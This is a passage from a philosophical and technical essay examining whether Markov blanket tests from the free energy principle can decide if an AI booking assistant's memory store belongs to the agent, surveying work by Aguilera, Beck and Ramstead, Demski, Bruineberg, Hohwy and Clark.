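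They demonstrate this with a system of three variables, one internal, one external and one for the blanket, which they built to have a blanket in its steady state. They start it as if someone had just observed the blanket variable. The internal and external variables become dependent on each other, and then the dependence dies away. It lasts longer when the random fluctuations are slower. A second system, with categorical variables, behaves similarly.

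This does show that a system can have memory and also have a blanket in its steady state. For the assistant, though, the test can accept the store as part of the agent only once the store has nothing relevant in it. Suppose the user never mentions seats again, no answer reveals the note, and the software has a 10% chance of deleting the note after each turn. The information that the note shares with her preference then falls from 0.531 bits to 0.185 after ten turns and to less than 0.003 after fifty. The store-inside boundary eventually passes the test, but by then the note is almost certainly gone.

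Even this doesn't work for a store that stays useful. Suppose that in each turn there is a 10% chance that the user restates her preference, with the same accuracy as before, and the software rewrites the note. There is also a 10% chance that the software deletes the note, and otherwise it leaves the note alone. Her preference can change too, with a 1% chance per turn that a coin toss resets it. This system reaches a steady state in which the store holds a note half the time. Yet whenever the current message contains nothing about seats, the note and her preference still share about 0.24 bits of information. This dependence persists in the steady state because the user keeps renewing the memory. Parr and colleagues showed that a system can have both memory and a steady-state blanket, but this assistant has the memory without the blanket.

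### Using the whole history

Another response is to change what the blanket contains. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, argue that there is rarely a reason to expect the inside and outside to be independent given only the current sensory and active states, and often a reason to expect the opposite. But given the whole history of those states, the inside and outside are independent under mild assumptions. The paper's terms for the two versions are the time-synchronous blanket (here, the same-time blanket) and the time-unrolled blanket (here, the whole-history blanket).

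We can see why the whole-history version works by writing out the probability of everything that happens. If the noise in each group is separate and there is no direct influence, the probability of a complete history is the probability of the starting state times a product over all the steps:

$$\prod_i \underbrace{p(y_{i+1}\mid y_i,s_i,a_i)\,p(s_{i+1}\mid y_i,s_i,a_i)}_{\text{external and blanket only}}\;\underbrace{p(a_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,x_i)\,p(x_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,x_i)}_{\text{internal and blanket only}}.$$

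No factor contains both an internal and an external state. If the internal and external states were also independent at the start, given the blanket, the expression splits into one part for each side. The internal states then provide no information about the external states beyond what the blanket's full history provides.

For the assistant, the relevant history includes the first message. The note exactly copies what that message said about seats, so anyone who knows the message learns nothing more about the user's preference from the note, and the 0.531 bits fall to zero. The store-outside boundary still scores zero, so both boundaries pass.

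Now add an outside edit. The user opens the settings page and sets the note to her true preference. Someone who knows only her messages is still unsure what she prefers, because the first message was wrong 10% of the time. The note now removes all of that uncertainty:

$$I(M;W \mid Q_1,\ldots,Q_t) = h(0.1) = 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

Counting the edit as part of the blanket brings this back to zero, since the edit already contains whatever the note says.

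| What the blanket contains | Leak, store-inside | Leak, store-outside |
|---|---|---|
| Present values, before the answer | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| Whole history, no edit made | 0 | 0 |
| Whole history, edit made but left out | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| Whole history, edit included | 0 | 0 |

The third row appears to settle the question in favor of the store-outside boundary only because its blanket omits the edit, a channel through which the outside acts on the store. The no-direct-influence condition already rules out that omission. An engineer could use the 0.469-bit leak as a sign that something other than the user's messages is writing to the store, and should find out what it is. The fix is to add the missing channel to the blanket, after which the store-inside boundary passes again.

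The assumption about the start raises the same problem. If the company copies a user's preference from an older customer database before her first message, the store begins with information about her that can't be explained by her later messages. The modeler can remove this leak by treating the copying as an outside edit or by beginning the history earlier.

If a system starts out independent of its surroundings, any boundary that prevents direct influence between inside and outside will pass the whole-history test, so the test can't distinguish between two such boundaries. The same-time test does distinguish between them, but for a reason that would also exclude memory from a brain.

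### How often systems have a blanket

Memory is only one reason a same-time blanket may be missing. Critics of the free energy principle argue that such blankets are rare, at least in the kinds of system that interest biologists.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera and colleagues chose about the simplest systems that the theory could apply to. Their variables affect each other weakly, and each effect is proportional to its cause. They worked out how much dependence remains between inside and outside in the steady state, given the blanket, by expanding the answer in powers of the strengths of these effects. To a first approximation there is none. At the next level of accuracy, the term linking external and internal states is

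$$-\frac{1}{4\varsigma^2}\left(C_{ys}C_{xs}^{\mathsf T} + C_{ya}C_{xa}^{\mathsf T}\right),$$

where $\varsigma^2$ sets the amount of noise, $C_{ys}$ is the effect of the sensory states on the external ones, and the other letters work the same way. The term is generally not zero when a blanket state affects both sides. Each side then keeps some trace of the blanket's past fluctuations, which the blanket's current values no longer show. The first message plays a similar part in the booking assistant: it connects the note to the preference, but it is no longer among the current values.

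The term does vanish for particular strengths that happen to cancel, and for certain arrangements, such as a one-way loop through all four groups. With stronger effects, even these arrangements generally lose their blankets unless the influence between variables is perfectly symmetric. A living thing is unlikely to meet that condition, and so is the assistant, because its software passes a message to the model but the model can't rewrite the message. Aguilera and colleagues also dispute the theory's claim that a system with a blanket performs inference, but a boundary test doesn't rely on that claim.

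In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera and colleagues tested two systems with more complicated behavior than these. One was a pair of Lorenz systems, sets of three equations known for their chaotic motion, joined through one variable in each. Proponents had found a blanket in this pair by approximating its probabilities with a bell-shaped distribution. Aguilera's team instead used 10 million simulated trajectories without that approximation, and found that the conditional mutual information was clearly above zero. When they disconnected the two halves, it fell to almost nothing, as it should.

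The other system was an Ising model, a network of units that each take the value +1 or −1 and influence their neighbors. It had no direct connection between inside and outside, and its six units were few enough to calculate the probabilities exactly. The blanket was perfect when influence between the units was symmetric. Across 10,000 random versions of the network with asymmetric influence, the leak tended to grow as the system moved further from equilibrium. Sparse connections therefore don't guarantee a same-time blanket. But both systems had only six variables, and the researchers acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently.

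Sakthivadivel, a proponent of the theory, concedes in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) that its usual version, which deals with momentary states, is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version dealing with whole paths through time would restore the theory's explanatory power. If such a version conditions on the blanket's entire path, it brings back the whole-history test for the assistant, and both boundaries pass.

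### The weakened blanket

Raja and colleagues use the scarcity of Markov blankets to argue that the free energy principle has limited scope. Ramstead (2022) summarizes their argument in *One person's modus ponens*: anything the principle describes must have a Markov blanket, some interesting systems have none, and so the principle doesn't describe those systems. A candle flame is one of the harder cases because its boundary keeps shifting and the material inside it is constantly replaced.

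Ramstead accepts that the argument is valid but rejects the claim that some interesting systems have no blanket. He cites mathematical work, including a proof by Sakthivadivel, to argue that the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches one as the number of variables grows. These are "soft" blankets, which are weaker than the ones tested so far because they let some influence through. A blanket index measures how far a system is from having a strict blanket, which has an index of zero. The index tends to zero as systems get larger.

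The strict same-time test rejected too much, including brains, so this may well rescue the theory's claim to describe large systems. But it makes the theory worse at choosing between boundaries. If nearly every division of a large system has a soft blanket, the weakened test would reject almost nothing, and a soft blanket around the model and its store is no evidence that the two belong together. The model alone will probably have one as well, and so will the model together with half of its store.

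The test's result also depends on how finely the modeler describes the assistant. With one variable for the note and one for the preference, the leak is 0.531 bits, which is large for two variables that can share at most one bit. With a variable for every number the model computes and every word in the store, the system has billions of variables, and the result about large systems might apply, although its proof concerns sparsely connected systems and the numbers inside a language model are densely connected. Adding irrelevant variables can also make the leak look smaller. If the store holds another 1,000 notes that have nothing to do with the user, and the modeler averages the leak over all the notes, the score drops from 0.531 bits to about 0.0005, even though the seat note is as informative as before.

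One way to choose between the two boundaries is to prefer the one that leaks less. The frozen model has no memory of its own, so between calls it leaks nothing, however large the system is. This rule would therefore always leave the store outside when the store holds information that can't be inferred from the current blanket. The alternative is to set a limit on how much a boundary may leak and still pass, but the free energy principle doesn't specify one. In the two-variable description, a limit of 0.6 bits admits both boundaries, while a limit of 0.5 bits admits only the one that leaves the store outside.

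## Finding a blanket from recorded data

In the tests so far, the modeler proposed a boundary and then checked it. An algorithm that found the boundary from recordings of the system might mean the modeler no longer has to choose it. Beck and Ramstead (2025) present such an algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. Both work on the free energy principle, but they criticize most of its literature for assuming a blanket from the start, and they claim that their method removes the need for "arbitrary user-specified boundaries".

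### How the algorithm works

The system consists of many small elements, such as particles or points along a wire. The input is a table that gives a list of measurements $y_i(t)$ for each element $i$ at each time step $t$.

The algorithm assumes that a few hidden numbers drive all these measurements. Some describe the environment ($e$), some the boundary ($b$) and some the object ($z$). Apart from a constant offset, they change like this:

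$$\begin{bmatrix} e\\ b\\ z\end{bmatrix}_{t+1} = \begin{bmatrix} A_{ee} & A_{eb} & 0\\ A_{be} & A_{bb} & A_{bz}\\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} e\\ b\\ z\end{bmatrix}_{t} + \text{noise}.$$

The two zeros prevent the object and the environment from affecting each other directly, as the free energy principle requires. The result is a whole-history blanket, so it doesn't conflict with memory as a same-time blanket does. *Causal blankets* (2020) also points out this conflict.

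Each element also has a hidden label, $\omega_i(t)$, which is "environment", "boundary" or "object". The label determines which of the three groups of hidden numbers drives the element's measurements:

$$y_i(t) = C_{\omega}\,x(t) + D_{\omega} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ contains all the hidden numbers, $C_\omega$ picks out only those that belong to the element's label, and $D_\omega$ is a constant. Labels can change from one step to the next, but an element moving between object and environment has to spend at least one step in the boundary, as food does when it passes through a cell's membrane. A label can also have several roles, each with its own $C$ and $D$, because two parts of the environment may look quite different.

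Fitting the model means estimating everything except the measurements. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Work out how probable each label is for each element at each time, given the current estimates of the hidden numbers.
2. Re-estimate the hidden numbers, given those labels.
3. Update the matrices and the probabilities of changing labels.

Beck and Ramstead ran 50 rounds of fitting, repeated this at least ten times for each system, and kept the result with the highest evidence lower bound. This score is higher when a fit explains the measurements well and lower when the fit is more complex.

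According to the documentation of *pyDMBD*, the algorithm's code, the user still has to set several things before fitting, including how many elements there are, how many measurements each has (the same for all), how many hidden numbers are in each group, how many roles each label has, and how many objects there are. The fit can leave some of this capacity unused, so a high setting isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone also has to decide what counts as an element, and the fitting procedure can't revise that choice.

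### What it found in simple systems

The burning fuse is the most convincing of the four demonstrations, because critics had used flames as examples of things without a blanket. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames moving along a line of fuel and recorded the temperature, fuel and oxidizer at 200 places and 800 moments. The algorithm labeled the burning zone as the object and the strips just ahead of and behind it as the boundary. The labels moved along the fuse with the flame, and when a flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs gave odd results, such as labeling the burned part of the fuse as the object, but they had lower scores.

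The results for Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, were less clear. In the most common solution, the moving balls are the object, the still ones are the environment, and the boundary exists only briefly, during collisions. In the next most common solution, the still balls are the boundary, a ball swinging on the right is the object, and a ball swinging on the left is the environment. Both solutions match ways people see the toy, as a single pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls. Matching how people see a system is a reasonable standard for a method of describing motion, but a test of whether a memory store belongs to an agent needs to give a single answer.

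The Lorenz system has only one element, a point that moves chaotically between two loops. The algorithm labeled this point "object" near the left loop, "environment" near the right loop and "boundary" while it crossed between them, even though a single point has no inside. The algorithm also changed its labels over time in Particle Lenia, a simulation whose particles gather into a shape like a cell. It used five of the 11 objects it was allowed: the initial disorder, an early membrane, a later membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It therefore counted the same membrane as two objects.

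The labels can therefore mark phases of a system's behavior as well as its parts. For the booking assistant, the simplest description might label everything "object" during a call and "environment" between calls. We could then tell from the labels when the assistant is busy, but not who owns the note.

### The reply to critics

Critics such as Bruineberg and colleagues objected that a system has too many blankets and that finding one depends on modeling decisions. Beck and Ramstead accept much of the first point and call the definition "too expansive to be of practical use". Earlier work tried to narrow the choice by requiring blankets to stay fixed. Beck and Ramstead argue that this requirement excludes flames but still allows any arbitrary stretch of fuse.

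Their solution is to add Occam's razor, a principle from outside the theory. The best labeling is the one that gives the simplest adequate description of the whole system. They attribute many of the criticisms to the literature's focus on static blankets and say their demonstrations resolve the debate about moving ones.

The fuse resolves the complaint about flames. The reply to the objection about modeling decisions is weaker, because simplicity depends on what the modeler recorded and on the settings above. This matters for the assistant because both of its boundaries passed the whole-history test, so the choice between them would depend entirely on the preference for simplicity.

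### What it would take to run it on the assistant

Nobody appears to have published a run of this algorithm on a language-model system. An engineer applying it to the booking assistant would have to make several decisions. The figures below are calculations for this example.

The natural elements to record are the message, the retrieved text, the model's computation, the answer, the new note, the store's content and any outside edits. Ordinary software logs can supply all of these except the computation, which requires access to the numbers inside the model. A company that rents its model from another firm usually can't record those numbers, and without them it has no data for anything inside a boundary that leaves the store out. If the boundary includes the store, only the user's preference lies outside it. No log contains that preference, so the engineer would need some record from the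 user's side, such as the seats she books elsewhere.

Even with complete logs, the labels wouldn't show which part is the agent. The equations are symmetric between object and environment, so if the engineer gives both equally many hidden numbers and roles, swapping the labels leaves the score unchanged. A result that labels the model as the object and the store as its environment would then fit equally well with the labels reversed.

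**How to turn text into numbers.** The retrieval software already converts text into vectors, which the engineer could reuse. But "prefers aisle seats" and "prefers window seats" are about the same topic, so their vectors may be close together, and the difference could look like noise in the fit. She could instead record the note as +1 for aisle and −1 for window. That would work better, but only because she already knows which part of the note matters.

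The algorithm also assumes that effects are proportional to their causes, which isn't true of retrieval. Suppose half of all messages concern flights, and the software retrieves the seat note only for those. If we record the note as +1 or −1, and the retrieved text as the same value or 0 when nothing is retrieved, the best proportional prediction is half the note's value, whatever the message says. This prediction explains only half of the variation in the retrieved text, and the algorithm treats the rest as noise, although the software is completely predictable. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge this weakness and say that the current version can't be relied on for prediction. Extra roles for the retrieved text might help, but the engineer would also have to choose how many.

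Each time step should be a single operation of the software. If a step covers a whole turn, the retrieved text and the answer it leads to fall in the same step, and the equations miss that influence because they carry influence between groups only from one step to the next. With single-operation steps, most elements have nothing new to record at most steps, so the engineer must decide whether to repeat the last value or enter a zero. Repeating it makes an old message look like a lasting state, much like a note. Using clock time is worse, because with one row per minute, a three-week gap between conversations adds 30,240 rows in which nothing happens.

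**Stores that rarely change.** If the log covers one user whose note never changes, any label with a spare role can reproduce the note's value using the constant $D_\omega$, so the data don't favor one label over another. Pooling logs from many users helps because their notes differ, but each note still changes only when someone writes to it. Suppose a note flips from +1 to −1 once in 100 steps. The fit treats this change as random noise spread over all the steps, with a typical size of 0.2. The actual write is a jump of 2, ten times the typical size, so it is very unlikely under the fitted model, even though writes are the part of the recording that shows what controls the store.

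Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* describes another algorithm that had the same problem. The algorithm groups variables that share information, tests whether each group has a blanket with only a small leak, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. In simulations, it was likely to put variables that rarely changed in the wrong category, and Zarncke rewrote the simulated agents to avoid rare changes. The algorithm also first filters variables for activity, so a note that stayed the same throughout the recording might never reach the blanket test.

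Zarncke also proposes, but has not yet implemented, a measure of whether a variable $m$ works as memory:

$$\Delta_m(k) = I\big(m_{t-k};\, I_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, I_t \setminus \{m\}\big).$$

Inside the brackets, $S$, $A$ and $I$ are the agent's sensory, active and internal variables. The formula gives the information that $m$'s value $k$ steps ago provides about the agent's next internal state, beyond what the other current values provide. It applies only to variables already inside the agent, which limits its use for a memory store. It can also give a high score to a note that nothing ever reads. If half of such notes say "aisle" and half say "window", and they never change, each one scores one bit because its old value predicts its next one. Zarncke warns that slow variables can look like memory for this reason.

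When the data are this uninformative, the modeler's preferences can decide the result. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extends Beck and Ramstead's algorithm by adding requirements that an object should meet, such as how hot the outside of a cup may get. In one simulation, all 30 points on a cup gave almost identical readings. Using the same data, the boundary contained six points in all five runs with the requirements for an espresso cup, and three points in every run with those for a travel mug. Possati's code sorted the points by their average readings, which is much cruder than the original algorithm, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it would arise.

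Possati provides a useful way to check a labeling, by measuring how much better it fits than the runner-up before adding any requirements. An engineer could fit the assistant's logs once with the store labeled as inside the agent and once with it labeled as outside, then report the difference in score. If the difference were close to zero, the recordings would not determine the boundary, even if the algorithm had drawn a clean one.

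### When the store moves

Labels that change suit flames better than software, even though an operator can copy a memory store, split it between two products or attach it to a different model.

Detaching a store may take only a change of address in a settings file, so the store can leave the agent in one step. The algorithm doesn't allow a direct move from object to environment, so it would have to label the store as boundary for at least one step in between. A split is even harder to represent, because a store recorded as one element has only one label, and the algorithm can't label half of it as environment. The engineer would need to have recorded each note separately from the beginning.

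Zarncke's algorithm merged agents that did exactly the same thing into one agent, even when they were in different places. It would probably merge two identical copies of a store too, until someone edited one of them. The algorithm also quickly merged agents that shared resources, so it might identify two assistants using one store as a single agent.

It may be easier to find out when a store moved from one model to another. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) presents a method that uses Markov blankets to divide a recording into periods with different causal relationships, and tests it on IT monitoring data, which resembles the assistant's logs. So far the experiments cover only proportional effects and two or three periods, and moments close to a switch are hard to assign to a period. The method could perhaps date the store's move to within a few steps, but it wouldn't identify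 the model the store belonged to before or after.

### Demski's grasshopper

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection to using blankets for things that move, and credited it to Sam Eisenstat. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates it with a grasshopper. Suppose each variable in a causal graph describes one small region of space at one moment. The grasshopper may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so the modeler has to choose it without knowing which way the grasshopper will go. If the region inside the blanket includes both paths, it contains some empty air. If it includes only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be, it leaves the grasshopper out after the first hop.

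Waiting to observe the variables' values doesn't help identify a blanket, because conditional independence is a property of their probabilities before the values are known. Once every value is known, all the variables are trivially independent of each other.

The same thing can happen to a store. Suppose the graph has a variable for each disk's contents in two data centers, and the software moves the user's notes to whichever center is closer to her that day. Any fixed set of disks will sometimes include another customer's data or leave out her notes.

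The earlier graph of the booking assistant avoids this because its variable $M_t$ stands for the store's content wherever the software keeps it. Demski anticipated this approach. A modeler can give the agent its own variable at each moment, wherever the agent is, but must first work out what the agent is, and by then doesn't need the blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity that makes one part of the world independent of another, even if it isn't a variable in the graph but is calculated from many of them. The temperature of the grasshopper's skin is such a quantity, even though the skin moves, and so is the text on whichever disk currently holds the user's notes. Demski accepted this, marked his original argument as no longer endorsed, and added that he had needlessly assumed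 that blankets must relate neatly to a causal graph.

Wentworth then objected to his own reply. We presumably can't know which calculated quantity is the agent's blanket unless we know where the agent will be, in which case we have already found the agent. He still believed that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but thought the simplest version of the idea lacked some account of where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that someone can know that skin temperature and the like form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

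Demski seems right about that, but it helps less when searching for a blanket. The software that stores the user's notes keeps a table of which disk holds what, and an engineer can use it to work out the store's text at any moment. The table works because its designers had already decided which data make up the store. Beck and Ramstead's labels are an attempt to learn such a table from recordings, which requires informative data that a rarely edited store doesn't provide.

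The wider definition also has a drawback, which Demski pointed out. The arrows in a causal graph let us tell the agent's inputs from its outputs and predict what an intervention would do, but a calculated quantity has no arrows of its own. One way to recover them is to draw a second, simpler causal graph and specify how each intervention in it corresponds to changes in the detailed one. Setting the note to "window" would then mean finding the right disk and changing the text there. This works while there is only one copy. If the software keeps a backup on another disk and someone edits only one copy, the note has no single value in the simpler graph until the engineer decides which copy counts.

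## Whether a blanket that passes is a real boundary

Suppose a modeler has settled how to draw the booking assistant, and the boundary with the memory store inside passes, as it does under the whole-history test once the blanket includes the outside edits. This means that, given every message, answer and edit so far, the user's seat preference provides no further information about what the store contains or what the model computes. That result is about probabilities, and researchers disagree about whether a blanket can ever justify the further claim that the note about aisle seats is part of the assistant.

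### From Pearl blankets to Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the term "Markov blanket" now covers two different things. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a model that a researcher can use to identify which variables she can ignore when she estimates another one. A Friston blanket is a boundary in the world, such as the membrane of a cell, and is named after Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the free energy principle with his colleagues.

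1. Blankets began as a tool for "inference with a model". A researcher draws a graph of a system and uses it to estimate what she can't observe. The blanket belongs to her graph, which is a map of the system and not the system itself.
2. Work on the free energy principle often treats the blanket as part of the system. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a paper that first says a boundary "can be described as" a Markov blanket. A page later, the same paper says a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket".
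3. Proponents then use blankets for "inference within a model". Here the part of the system inside the blanket is itself an agent, which infers what lies outside.
4. The mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't show that a system contains such an agent, or that the agent's edge lies where the blanket does.

Treating a blanket as an agent's real boundary therefore requires further assumptions. Bruineberg and colleagues present this as a dilemma. Without those assumptions, the blanket is a sound tool but can't establish where an agent ends. Adding them might make that possible, but the answer would then depend mostly on the assumptions.

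Agents may still have real boundaries. Bruineberg and colleagues allow that the more ambitious project of using Markov blankets to find them could be valid and interesting, and object only to defending it by pointing to the success of blankets in statistics. On their view, an engineer can use whichever boundary suits her task, but she can't tell from its blanket whether the store is part of the assistant.

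### What a real boundary around the store would assume

Bruineberg and colleagues find many of these assumptions in a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles drift through a fluid and form a clump. Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), sets out the calculation. A matrix $A$ records which of 128 particles affect which others. If $A_{ij}=1$ means that particle $j$ affects particle $i$, then the matrix

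$$B = A + A^{\mathsf T} + A^{\mathsf T}A$$

has a nonzero entry wherever Pearl's rule puts one particle in another's blanket. The program picks the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and then finds their blanket, which surrounds them on the screen like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the particles mostly affect their near neighbors.

Claiming a real boundary around the assistant and its store would require similar assumptions, including one about which influences count. Friston's program includes electrochemical forces but ignores the Newtonian forces that also act on the particles, and Bruineberg and colleagues find no justification for this. The assistant's graph includes the text that passes between its parts but omits other influences, such as the delay when the model and the store share a busy server.

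Any use of Pearl's rule also requires someone to choose what starts inside the blanket. In the simulation, that was eight particles. For the assistant, this choice is what we wanted the test to decide.

Another assumption is that one level of detail is the right one. Sensory states are meant to be the nearest outside causes of what happens inside, but we can usually find a nearer cause by describing the system in more detail. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that in the knee-jerk reflex, the doctor's hammer strikes a tendon, and the signal reaches the neurons later. Similarly, software turns the retrieved note into numbers before the model processes it, and the model then transforms those numbers many times. If the nearest cause marks the edge of the agent, each more detailed description could move that edge further into the model.

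Finally, the modeler must assume that the inside is an agent and that its sensory and active states amount to perceiving and acting. When the assistant retrieves a note, it perceives what the note says if the store is outside, because the note is then a sensory state, and remembers it if the store is inside. The conditional independences fit both descriptions equally well.

An engineer might have good reasons for each of these choices, but they would be about servers, text and what the assistant is for. She could give most of them without calculating a blanket.

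### Replies to the distinction

Ramstead supports his view that Pearl and Friston blankets are one construct in two mathematical settings by comparing them to numbers. The number 1 is the same in the whole numbers and the real numbers, even though no whole number lies between 0 and 1 and infinitely many real numbers do. In the same way, a blanket gains new properties when the variables change over time, but it is still a blanket.

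This is a good answer to anyone who thinks proponents have simply misused a definition, but it still needs further assumptions. We can't assume that an object keeps or gains a property when the setting changes. For example, "nothing lies between 0 and 1" is true of whole numbers but false of real numbers. Someone would still have to establish whether a blanket marks an agent's physical edge.

Ramstead also defends an instrumentalist reading of the free energy principle, on which scientific models are useful fictions. Bruineberg and colleagues had quoted a 2019 paper in which he and others called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological", meaning that the claims concern what exists. In the same paper, Ramstead and his co-authors also wrote of "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries", and later of "placing" a blanket around the human species.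 Ramstead says the critics misunderstood the project, which was to model boundaries and improve the models by comparing them with evidence.

The evidence he has in mind is Bayesian model evidence, the probability that a model gives to the recorded data. Suppose two modelers use the same graph of the assistant, with the same probabilities, and differ only in which variables they label as inside. Then, for any log of the assistant's behavior,

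$$\frac{P(\text{log} \mid \text{store inside})}{P(\text{log} \mid \text{store outside})} = 1.$$

No amount of data can favor either label. The ratio can differ from 1 only if the choice of boundary also changes what the model predicts, as it can in Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, where the labels restrict the equations. So the instrumentalist reading protects the theory from the charge of bad metaphysics, but it makes the two labels for the note equally useful fictions.

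Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that the two readings differ but place them at the ends of a continuum. A researcher can start with a blanket as a convenient tool and then add detail about how the boundary works, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. These details make the model more specific about causes and more realistic. Seth and colleagues regard them as part of the explanation rather than merely extra assumptions.

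That seems right for a cell. For the assistant, a modeler could add who has permission to edit notes and how the software ranks them and handles conflicts between them. These details would make the graph a better account of the store, but they are true whichever side of the boundary the store is on, so the modeler could move far along the continuum with either boundary.

The same paper distinguishes being a model of something from having one. A Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates an engine's speed, can count as *being* a model of its environment, while a brain that predicts its sensory input is better described as *having* one. Seth and colleagues suggest that saying a system has a model can be justified if it leads to testable predictions that researchers wouldn't have made otherwise. If we claim that the assistant, including its store, has a model of its user, we might predict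 that changing her note to "window" will change her next booking. Someone who sees the store as a timetable would predict the same thing, so the experiment would confirm that the note affects her bookings without supporting the claim that it is inside the assistant.

Another reply to Bruineberg and colleagues is that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary. On this view, the theory's reliance on auxiliary assumptions needn't be arbitrary or show that blankets are only tools. Almost any theory needs such assumptions when someone applies it. An astronomer who predicts a planet's path from the law of gravity has to say which other bodies are nearby, and she can check. Some assumptions about the store can also be checked. For example, a modeler who assumes that only the user and the assistant can change the notes can check this in the access log.

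The best reply to the dilemma may well be that the model could be one agent, and the model with its store a larger agent that contains it. Both boundaries would then be real, and a test that accepts both would be working properly. But whether the note belongs to "the agent" would have no answer until someone specified which agent they meant, and that can't be determined from an access log.

### Hohwy and Clark on the notebook

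The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses Markov blankets to argue that the mind has a fixed boundary and that notebooks lie outside it. In passages quoted in Clark's *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, he places the start of the mind at the sensory receptors and its end mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's signals for movement arrive. For Hohwy, an agent is a system that keeps its prediction errors low on average over the long run. A hunter with a gun may do this briefly when he shoots a tiger, but the system that does it over a lifetime is most likely the ordinary organism. Hohwy also objects that if a notebook is outside one boundary and inside another, there are two overlapping agents in one person.

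Clark, who devised the notebook argument with Chalmers, agrees that agents have blankets but denies that any one blanket is special. A person's cells and the microbes in her body also have blankets, and which one we pick out depends on what we want to explain. Blankets can also change during a life. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly has a different body and different senses but is still the same living thing. Clark thinks people change in a similar way when they come to rely on tools.

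Hohwy and Clark can agree on every independence that the assistant's graph implies, including the blankets of both boundaries. Hohwy's view of notebooks suggests leaving the store outside. Clark's view lets us include it when explaining why the assistant keeps booking aisle seats, and leave it out when explaining how the model reads a prompt. Measuring more independences wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about whether one blanket has a special status, and no independence fact establishes that.

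Clark has a useful answer to the argument that the store should be excluded because its notes do nothing until the model receives them as input. He imagines aliens whose brains store some memories as exact images. An image stays inert until the alien retrieves it, and the alien then has to interpret it much as it interprets what it sees. A note in the store works the same way. We would still count the images as part of the alien's mind, so he argues that we can't exclude a notebook just because it works as they do.

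Clark says that at most we could require such a resource to be properly embedded in a larger system that reduces prediction error. The alien's brain chooses when to store and retrieve an image. The booking assistant only partly matches this, because the model decides what to write but the software searches the store on every message. An assistant that ran its own searches would be a closer match.

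Hohwy's long-run standard is also harder to apply to the assistant than to a person. If the user's preference never changes, the figures from the earlier example imply that the assistant will choose correctly in 90% of later requests that don't mention seats if it follows the note, and in 50% without it. A person who loses her notebook keeps learning, but a frozen model doesn't. Hohwy could reply that the model already predicts most text well without notes. Whether the long-run standard includes the store therefore depends on whether we average errors over these requests or over text in general.

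His worry about overlapping agents is more pressing for software than for people. If two models share one store, there are at least five candidates: each model alone, each model with the store, and all three together. Clark could accept all five as units that suit different explanations, but then the note would belong to only three of them.

Clark's account of change has a related difficulty. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* points out that Friston's simulation finds a new blanket at each moment without arguing that successive blankets belong to the same entity. Clark would answer that they are stages of one continuous process, which works well for the caterpillar because its genes drive the change. But suppose the assistant's operator replaces the model with a newer one and keeps the store. The user may think she has the same assistant, since the store still has her seat, while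 an engineer may say it's a new assistant with old data. Clark says that creatures like us knit their own blankets, but here the operator made the change, and it isn't obvious which process has continued.

### Having a blanket without being an agent

Even if a blanket did mark a real boundary, whatever was inside might not be an agent. A rock has a fairly clear boundary, but nobody takes this as evidence that it is an agent. The boundary is clear in that, roughly speaking, someone who knows the full history of the forces and heat at the rock's surface will learn nothing more about its surroundings by cutting it open.

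The memory store is only a database, but under Pearl's rule its content has its own Markov blanket, made up of the notes, outside edits, retrieved texts and messages. If the model and the store pass the test together, we can separate them from their surroundings, but this isn't evidence that they make up an agent.

We could require information to flow through the blanket, which would exclude the rock but not the store, which constantly takes in notes and provides text. We could also require the system to keep its boundary intact. That would exclude the rock too, since it can't repair itself the way an injured person can. But database software can restore a store from a backup after a disk fails, and a thermostat also corrects disturbances. If maintenance distinguishes agents, it must matter who does the maintaining.

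### Whether an artifact draws its own boundary

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, base their theory of agency on organizational closure, which means that an organism produces and maintains the conditions that its own processes depend on. A cell, for instance, builds and repairs its membrane. The organism has therefore distinguished itself from its surroundings before anyone draws a graph. A Markov blanket can only redescribe that distinction, not explain why the boundary exists or why it matters to the organism.

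They call their position constrained realism. A researcher constructs the blanket, but how the organism works limits which blankets are adequate. This gives them a reason, which Bruineberg and colleagues lack, to prefer some blankets over others without claiming that an organism literally is a statistical model. They check a blanket by asking whether the process inside it receives disturbances through genuine measuring structures, affects the rest of the organism through genuine control structures, and helps to maintain the processes that maintain it.

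The assistant and its store might meet the first two, since messages come in and bookings go out, but the last is much harder to satisfy. Good notes may please users, whose payments may keep the servers running, but the operator maintains the servers and could stop for reasons unrelated to the notes. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that the purpose of a conventional artifact usually comes from its user or designer. They also argue that current AI systems can be very skilled without having any stake in their own survival, but they don't rule out artificial systems that have one.

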